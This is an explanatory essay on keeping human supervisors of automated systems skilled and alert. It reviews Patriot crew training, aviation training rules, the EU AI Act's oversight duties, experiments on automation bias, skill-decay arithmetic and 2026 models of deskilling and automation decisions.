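Graves and colleagues had already built a tool to give new crew members some of the judgement that experts acquire over a career. The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer runs on an ordinary computer and has one beginner module, one intermediate module and three advanced modules. It shows a series of still radar images from an imaginary war in the south-eastern United States. At each "decision-triggering event", such as several aircraft attacking at once while a launcher needs repair, the trainee ranks possible actions and selects the facts that most influenced the choice.

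The scoring is an attempt to deal with the problem of several valid routes. A panel of four experienced Patriot soldiers discussed each situation and agreed on an answer, and the program measures how far the trainee's ranking is from theirs. It adds up the squared differences:

D = Σ (uᵢ − eᵢ)²

where uᵢ is the trainee's rank for option i and eᵢ is the panel's. Options left out of the top three all count as rank 4. In one of the researchers' examples the worst possible score is 26. A trainee who scores 2 has deviated by about 8 per cent, which the program reports as "similar" to the experts, while one who scores 24 has deviated by 92 per cent and is "dissimilar".

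This gives partial credit and doesn't assume that only one sequence is correct. It still treats the panel's answer as the best, so a trainee who finds a different but equally good solution loses points. Some of the soldiers who tried the program disputed the experts' reasoning, and one pointed out that his own battery's procedures called for different answers. Such an argument could be the most useful part of a session with an instructor, but a soldier working alone just gets a lower score.

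The program gives less help as it gets harder. Beginners receive feedback after every decision, but trainees in the advanced modules may make several decisions first and discover a bad one from its consequences, including catastrophic ones. This allows the kind of failure that Klein and Pierce wanted. However, the program collects the relevant data onto one page for each decision, so trainees practise weighing evidence but not finding it. If Klein is right that people who rely on filtered information never learn to search, this program does not teach that skill.

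In the validation, only twenty soldiers used the trainer, for an average of two hours and 13 minutes in a single session. None was a commissioned officer, although new officers in charge of firing were part of the intended audience. Average scores fell from 76 per cent in the beginner's module to between 42 and 53 per cent in the advanced ones. The drop confirms that the modules got harder, but it cannot show whether the soldiers were learning.

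To judge whether the training improved the soldiers' skills, the researchers relied on the soldiers' own opinions. After the session, 18 of them rated their skills in 11 areas, both as they had been before the training and as they were now. Ratings rose in all 11 areas, and the rise was statistically significant in six. For example, the average rating for setting work priorities rose from 3.9 to 4.9 on a scale from 0 to 7. But people who have just spent two hours on a course may well underestimate how skilled they were before it. With 11 comparisons, some rises may also look significant by chance, and none of the six would remain significant after the simplest correction for this.

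The area closest to the Tornado shootdown, responding when the system misclassifies something, was not among the six. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether two hours of training on a laptop improved anyone's performance in real operations, and they recommend the tool as a supplement to existing training. The results support that use, mainly because 18 of 20 soldiers found the scenarios realistic and 15 found them challenging.

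### What regulators now ask for

Since March 2019, a federal regulation on "extended envelope training" (14 CFR 121.423) has required American airlines to give their pilots simulator practice in hand-flying with unreliable airspeed, the emergency in the invented exercise. It also covers slow flight, recovery from a full stall, and departures and arrivals flown by hand. The regulation ensures that pilots encounter these situations, but a pilot who knows beforehand that a session includes unreliable airspeed doesn't have to detect the problem unprompted.

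The FAA's 2022 guidance on flightpath management is broader, treating hand-flying, the use of automation and monitoring as parts of one job. It recommends that airlines train pilots in all three and give them opportunities to fly by hand in normal operations. Because it is an advisory circular, it does not bind airlines as the regulation does, so they can adapt the training to their routes or provide less of it.

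Evidence-based training comes closest to the method of Hawley and colleagues. The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization published a manual for it in 2013. In traditional recurrent training, pilots repeat a fixed set of manoeuvres, especially engine failures. An evidence-based programme chooses its subjects from accident reports and data on actual flights, and instructors assess broad competencies such as workload management and communication as well as manual flying. Each session begins with an evaluation of the crew's training needs and later includes scenarios that address them. European rules let approved airlines replace much of the traditional checking with evidence-based programmes.

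Training can follow good rules and still be poorly coached. Halldale's *Preparing Pilots for Pressure* (2026), a trade-press preview of a training conference, reports Michael Varney's view that many programmes have come to focus on assessment and neglect the learning they were meant to produce. Varney helped create evidence-based training while at Airbus, but he now runs a training company and was presenting his own alternative, so he has an interest in finding fault. His claim is still plausible, because an airline can more easily show a regulator a completed grade sheet than show that an instructor changed how a pilot thinks.

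The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets general requirements for the supervision of "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Article 14 requires the supplier to provide the system in a form that lets supervisors understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The form must also enable them to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, known in the Act as automation bias.

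These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists itself, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Act excludes military systems and leaves most requirements for civil aircraft to aviation law, so it would not govern the training of Patriot crews or, for the most part, airline crews.

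The Act is far less specific than the aviation rules. It does not say how many hours an overseer should practise, what standard she should reach or how to test her. Some vagueness is unavoidable in a law that covers both recruitment and power grids. An employer could try to meet the duty with a slide that explains automation bias, but even the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial, who had taken a whole course on evaluating AI output, did worse when the advice was wrong. A recruiter's employer would learn more by adding a few applications that the software had ranked wrongly to her normal work and checking whether she caught them.

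## What training and practice can and cannot fix

Planted errors can be used to train people as well as test them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared two kinds of training with an automated aid. They warned all participants that the aid could fail, and let half of them see it fail during training.

### Letting trainees see the automation fail

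Twenty-four engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. Automatic controls kept the cabin's oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within limits. When something broke, a computerised aid normally raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the repair steps. The students could check the aid against tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the past four minutes, but each reading appeared only when they clicked on it and vanished after ten seconds. This let the researchers count how often the students checked each reading.

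The students practised finding and repairing faults by hand on the first day and learned to use the aid on the second. During training, the aid failed to report two of the ten faults for half of the students, and the experimenter made sure through feedback that they knew about these failures. The aid worked perfectly for the other students. All the students then supervised the system for 100 minutes, in which 14 faults occurred. The aid did not report the 10th or the 13th, and it gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th. The results cover 23 students, because one did not follow the instructions.

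| | Warned only | Warned and shown failures |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute when there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |

Seeing failures in training made a large difference to how students handled the first unreported fault, but almost none to how they handled the second. By then the other students had also experienced a failure, which seems to have taught them about as much as the training had. The benefit of the training was that students experienced their first failure where it could do no harm. This matters a good deal for a missile crew, whose first failure may kill somebody, but much less for a clerk who can correct a wrong invoice the next day.

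The groups were small (the percentages for the first fault fit eight students out of ten and two out of eleven). The test took place on the same day as the training with the aid, so it cannot show whether the students would still have been alert after six months of faultless operation. More frequent checking also may not explain the result, because the students who noticed the first unreported fault had not checked significantly more than those who missed it.

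The training did not help students catch the aid's wrong diagnosis. Seventeen of the 23 students ordered the repair it recommended, with nearly equal proportions in the two groups, although all of them had practised manual diagnosis the day before. Bahner and colleagues had identified the readings needed to verify each diagnosis. For the first nine faults, students who later rejected the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89 per cent of those readings on average, compared with 49 per cent for students who later accepted it.

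This measure partly meets Moray and Inagaki's demand for a standard of correct checking, though it does not show whether complete verification was worth the time. About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading that could have disproved it. Telling them to check more would not have helped, because they had the evidence but did not conclude from it that the diagnosis was wrong.

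In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, summarised by Bahner and colleagues, trainees who met wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm. They evidently learned to distrust only the function that had failed. That is sensible, since a system can be good at one job and bad at another, but it makes training more expensive. A course has to include a failure of every important function, and someone has to know what those failures are.

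### Ten minutes of manual control

Another remedy is to give the automated task back to the person for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tried this in 1996 with a flight simulation similar to the one in the 1993 complacency experiment. People did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand for three half-hour sessions while the computer handled the engine gauges. In one group, everybody took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only the people who had been monitoring poorly did. In the comparison groups, the computer handled the gauges throughout.

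In the first 40 minutes of the experiment, all participants caught few of the automation's failures. The two groups that then did ten minutes of manual work caught significantly more afterward. The manual work may have reminded them what a fault looked like, or it may have renewed their interest in the gauges. The explanation matters to employers because a simulator exercise might refresh workers' knowledge just as well, but renewing their interest would require frequent manual periods during the work itself. The experiment followed people for only another 40 minutes, so it provides little evidence of how frequent those periods would need to be.

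Handing a task back also increases workload, a drawback that can be ignored in a laboratory. A person who is already flying by hand and managing the fuel has more to do when they must monitor the gauges again, so an airline would have to choose a quiet moment to hand that task back.

### Does training prevent complacency?

These results seem to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. According to the review, simple practice cannot overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Yet Parasuraman and Manzey had each co-written one of the experiments that found an improvement.

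Differences in what people practised explain most of the conflict. Simple practice mostly gives people experience of the automation working. In the two remedies, by contrast, one group of trainees saw the aid fail, and the people in the 1996 experiment spent ten minutes without the automation.

The evidence conflicts more over automation bias, which is made up of two errors, overlooking a fault because the aid did not report it and following the aid's wrong advice. Seeing failures in training cut the first error from 80 to 18 per cent on the first occasion, so it is too strong to say that training has no effect on it, although some of the trained students still made it. The training had no effect on the second error, which the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study also made despite their course.

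The evidence supports only the claim that experiencing a particular failure makes people better at catching it for at least an hour or two. An employer who relies on such experience should still expect people to miss some failures, and should deliberately plant failures to measure how many they miss.

### How much practice would be enough?

Catching a failure is of little use if the supervisor has forgotten how to respond to it. Maintaining that skill takes repeated practice, and a simple calculation, using only invented figures, shows how quickly the hours add up.

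Suppose that the share of a skill a pilot retains after *t* months without practice is

exp(−t/12)

and that the airline wants it never to fall below 80 per cent. The pilot must then practise again after

t = 12 × ln(1/0.8) ≈ 2.7 months

or about four and a half times a year. If there are twenty rare situations to keep up, and each takes half an hour in the simulator, the pilot needs about 45 hours a year.

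| Change to the example | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| None | 45 |
| Five more situations, 25 in all | 56 |
| Retention of at least 90 per cent instead of 80 | 95 |
| Half the skill gone after 6.5 months instead of 8.3 | 57 |

The last row uses the rate at which people lost accuracy gains in the 2025 review of skill decay, so the invented rate is not especially pessimistic. The third row is perhaps the most important for anyone who sets a standard, because raising the standard by ten percentage points more than doubles the cost.

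New modes can add more training work than their number suggests, because pilots have trouble with how modes interact. Six modes form 15 pairs, and a seventh adds six more. If each pair needed its own half-hour exercise every year, the seventh mode would add three hours of training a year.

If the airline will pay for only 16 hours a year, the pilot can do 32 exercises. If these cover twenty situations, the pilot practises each one every seven and a half months, and retention falls to about 54 per cent between sessions. With 25 situations, it falls to 46 per cent. The airline could instead keep retention at 80 per cent for seven situations and not train the other thirteen. These figures illustrate the training double bind, in which each new feature makes the pilot worse at everything else unless someone pays for more hours.

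Actual rules are much simpler than this. Gan and Gan describe two American ones. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before resuming. An airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. Both rules mainly guarantee practice at normal operation. Reactor operators also rehearse certain abnormal events once a year, but if their skill at these faded at the invented rate, it would fall to 37 per cent by the next rehearsal.

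The exponential curve assumes that every session restores the skill completely and that the skill then fades as fast as before. People who have relearned something several times may well forget it more slowly, in which case the airline could space the sessions further apart as a pilot gained experience. The curve also assumes that the twenty situations are separate. Holding a steady pitch is useful in many emergencies, so one exercise may maintain part of several skills, and 45 hours could be too many.

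Other omissions make the figure too low. The list contains only situations that somebody has thought of. Retaining 80 per cent of a skill does not mean an 80 per cent chance of success, since a pilot who remembers four of the five steps for unreliable airspeed may still lose the aircraft. The calculation also leaves out attention, and a pilot with perfect retention can fail to notice when the skill is needed.

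### Why training cannot make up for poor design

An organisation can also reduce what people have to practise. Woods and Sarter argued in 1998 that training no longer had room to make up for design faults, so designers should treat ease of learning as a constraint. They wanted fewer modes, or at least simpler rules for switching between them. Different aircraft used different names for modes that did the same thing, so pilots had to learn new names for no benefit.

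Where complexity was unavoidable, Woods and Sarter wanted better feedback. They found that crews seldom discovered from the displays that they had misunderstood the automation. Crews usually found out when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as flying past the point where it should have begun to descend, and by then they might have little time left. The information was usually on the display, in the short labels that show the active modes, but one pilot told them that changes can creep in "unless you stare at it". Woods and Sarter doubted that telling pilots to look harder would work, and thought that small improvements to the labels would help little.

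They distinguished between putting data on a screen and making it easy to understand. They judged a display by whether it helps people notice things they were not looking for. They asked for displays that draw attention to changes of mode, show what the automation will do next, and let a pilot see at a glance that something is wrong. Their model was the moving map, which shows the aircraft's planned route across the ground. A pilot who has entered a wrong waypoint can see the line bend the wrong way before the aircraft turns. Pilots had no comparable display for the planned climb and descent.

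They also wanted crews to know when the automation was nearing its limits, such as when an autopilot applies more and more correction to keep the aircraft level with ice on one wing. A human pilot who had to hold the controls to one side would tell a colleague long before reaching the limit.

An alarm at a fixed limit is a poor substitute, because designers tend to set the limit too early or too late. A sound that plays whenever the automation moves a control surface would be worse, since it would mostly signal normal activity and distract the crew in an emergency. Woods and Sarter proposed a warning that grows gradually as the automation works harder. They admitted this is hard to design, because a correction that is extreme in calm cruise may be ordinary in turbulence. Adding a separate warning for every past accident would also give crews more signals than they could sort out.

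Pilots must also be able to act on what they see. In many systems they can only leave the whole job to the automation or take it all over, often while the situation is getting worse. Woods and Sarter wanted people to be able to correct part of the automation's plan and let it carry out the rest. A crew could then deal with a small problem without losing all the automation's help, and pilots would more often have been involved before they had to take over.

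### Does better design reduce the training?

The argument is persuasive, but Woods and Sarter did not test it. They recommended that the industry build prototypes and try them with crews, and they reported no comparison of how long pilots took to learn an old display and a new one.

Woods and Sarter's earlier survey offers a little support, because pilots often reported confusion about the vertical path, for which they had no picture like the moving map. But Woods and Sarter also point out that the vertical path is harder to display, because it involves time as well as three dimensions. That presumably makes it harder to understand too, so the missing picture may not be what confused the pilots.

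Removing a feature and adding a display are likely to have different effects on training. If Boeing had built the 737-300's autothrottle to disconnect whenever a pilot pulled the levers back, pilots would not have needed to learn to disconnect it themselves when they abandon a takeoff at low speed. A new display is one more thing to learn, as the improvements to Patriot were, so it reduces training only if it spares people something harder, such as memorising the conditions for a mode change.

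Better performance with a new display also doesn't show that pilots need less training. The display might help pilots who have had the usual course catch more errors, but an airline that then shortened the course could lose the whole gain. To test whether the display reduces the training needed, researchers could train one group on the old display and one on the new until both reached the same standard, count the hours, and test both groups some months later on failures they had not seen.

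Design has one clear economic advantage, because the manufacturer pays for it only once. In the invented example, a change that removed five of the twenty situations would save each pilot about 11 hours of practice a year. For an airline with 1,000 pilots, that is 11,000 simulator hours a year for as long as it flies the aircraft. However, the saving goes to the airlines rather than the manufacturer.

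### A model of skill kept in reserve

Better automation can also weaken the case for keeping people skilled, even when managers understand exactly what they are losing. In September 2026 Gan and Gan published a mathematical model of this effect, in which an organisation's staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working.

The model measures the ability to tell faulty work from sound work with a standard index from the study of perception:

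d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of errors that people catch, the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases they wrongly reject, and z converts each into standard deviations on a bell curve. The square of the index is convenient because, if the sources of evidence are independent, their contributions add up:

d′² = what an untrained person can see + trained skill + the checker

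In one of Gan and Gan's examples, these three values are 0.25, 2.46 and 6.25. They total 8.96, and d′ is the square root of that total, about 3. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, people then catch 91 per cent of errors. If the checker stops working, its 6.25 is lost and the total falls to 2.71, so people catch only 50 per cent of errors at the same false-alarm rate.

The total matters because extra evidence helps less when someone already has plenty. In the model, a first unit of skill raises detection from about 13 to 30 per cent without a checker, but only from 99.1 to 99.4 per cent with the best of the three checkers considered. An organisation that weighs the cost of practice against the errors it prevents will therefore provide less practice when it has a better checker.

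| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first stops | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

Over a long history that includes interruptions, the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors than the one with the weakest, 8.8 per cent compared with 15.0 per cent. But during interruptions it misses more, 41.3 per cent compared with 23.0 per cent. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the errors do and whether the work can stop until the checker is back, which is often possible for a software release but not for an airliner in flight.

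If the work has to continue without the checker, Gan and Gan suggest deciding how many errors people must catch on their own and keeping enough skill to meet that standard. That skill has to last until new training takes effect. Suppose people lose 10 per cent of their skill each period and training takes four periods to help. An organisation that starts with exactly the skill it needs will have 73 per cent of it by the fourth period. To still meet the standard then, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 times as much. Retraining people after the checker fails won't improve the decisions they make before the training takes effect.

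An easier precaution is to reject more cases while the checker is unavailable. If the organisation with the best checker accepted false alarms on 20 per cent of sound cases instead of 5 per cent, it would catch 50.6 per cent of errors at the start of an interruption instead of 21.5 per cent. It would also have many more cases to hold back or re-examine, so this works only where delays are acceptable.

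Gan and Gan chose the figures to illustrate the model, including a loss of 15 per cent of skill per period and a checker that is out of action a fifth of the time. None of the figures comes from a real organisation, and Gan and Gan did not say whether a period is a week or a year. The recovery in the last row depends on training that takes effect in the next period. With a longer delay, the organisation with the best checker would stay near its lowest point for longer.

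The direction of the main result is more certain than its size, but it still assumes that people and the checker supply the same kind of evidence, so that one can replace the other. If only an expert can interpret the checker's output, a better checker may make expertise more valuable. Even within the model, the result can reverse when the checker is weak and the organisation tolerates very few false alarms.

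The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has stopped, and it does not represent complacency. Most of the students in Bahner and colleagues' study accepted a wrong answer even though they had practised manual diagnosis the day before. An organisation could likewise have all the skill the model requires and still have this problem. Gan and Gan recognise this and propose testing people with and without the checker. If people and the checker together do worse than the sum of the evidence predicts, people may be deferring to the checker, or the two may overlap in what they detect.

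Such tests would have to be large. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d′² is about 0.8, while d′² for the organisation in the worked example would fall by only 0.37 in one period without practice. An employer would have to pool results from many people, or wait several periods, to see the decline. Gan and Gan propose introducing a checker to teams in random order and testing them regularly without it, which would be a much better test of deskilling than the before-and-after comparison in the Polish colonoscopy study. Nobody has yet run that experiment. The model clearly explains how good automation could erode a reserve of skill, but it is not evidence that this happens.

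### A scorecard for what to automate

A second model from 2026 is meant for use before an organisation automates anything. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a paper from the bank Santander's research laboratory, proposes five tests for each job. The job must first offer a net saving of at least 15 per cent. It then gets a score from 0 to 1 for each of four risks: losing knowledge that nobody has written down, losing the ability to cope when the system fails, having to restore human oversight if regulators demand it, and losing the trust of customers and staff. A score of 0.70 or more for any risk rules out full automation.

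The score for lost knowledge, for example, is

0.4 × (1 − κ) + 0.3 × IR + 0.3 × CM

where κ is how far the work can be written down as rules, IR is how hard the knowledge would be to rebuild, and CM is how much damage errors do. The paper applies the tests to four simplified jobs that all promise a saving of 50 per cent. Invoice entry passes everything, and the bank can automate it. A senior architecture review scores 0.80 for lost knowledge and stays with people. So does sorting computer incidents, which scores 0.82 for resilience, while a coach for managers may use AI but makes the decisions.

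The method's useful idea is that two jobs with the same saving can have very different consequences when the automation fails. To fill in the form, a manager must at least ask whether a manual backup exists and how long training someone takes. But the numbers are less exact than they look. Santander's researchers agreed the weights and thresholds among themselves, and adjusted one threshold to suit the four examples. In July 2026 they were comparing the method with past automation decisions but had no results. They also hadn't checked whether two people would rate the same job similarly.

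In one of the paper's examples, the result depends on the threshold and not on the weights. A job that needs five years' experience and a lot of expert judgement, and in which errors have a high impact, scores 0.56 for lost knowledge and passes. Its three component scores, 0.59, 0.44 and 0.64, are all below the threshold of 0.70, so the job would pass whatever weights the bank gave them. The paper reports that three of its four decisions survive an increase of at least 14 per cent in the thresholds. This shows that the arithmetic is fairly stable, but not that the decisions are right.

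The protocol is weakest on what happens after a job becomes partly automated. If regulation is the obstacle, Rodríguez Arias and colleagues recommend that AI do the work and a person supervise, but they do not say how much that person should practise or how anyone would test them. The protocol also gives a warning when automation takes up 80 per cent or more of the time in a process, but cancels it if the law requires a person at any step. It would cancel the warning even if that person were a loan officer who had approved the software's decisions for three years without working through an application herself.

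The comparison with past decisions could fix this if it covers what happened when the automation failed. The bank would need to find jobs it automated some years ago, score them as they were then, and check whether the high-scoring jobs took longer to recover from a breakdown. It could also ask the people who now supervise those jobs to do a day's work by hand.
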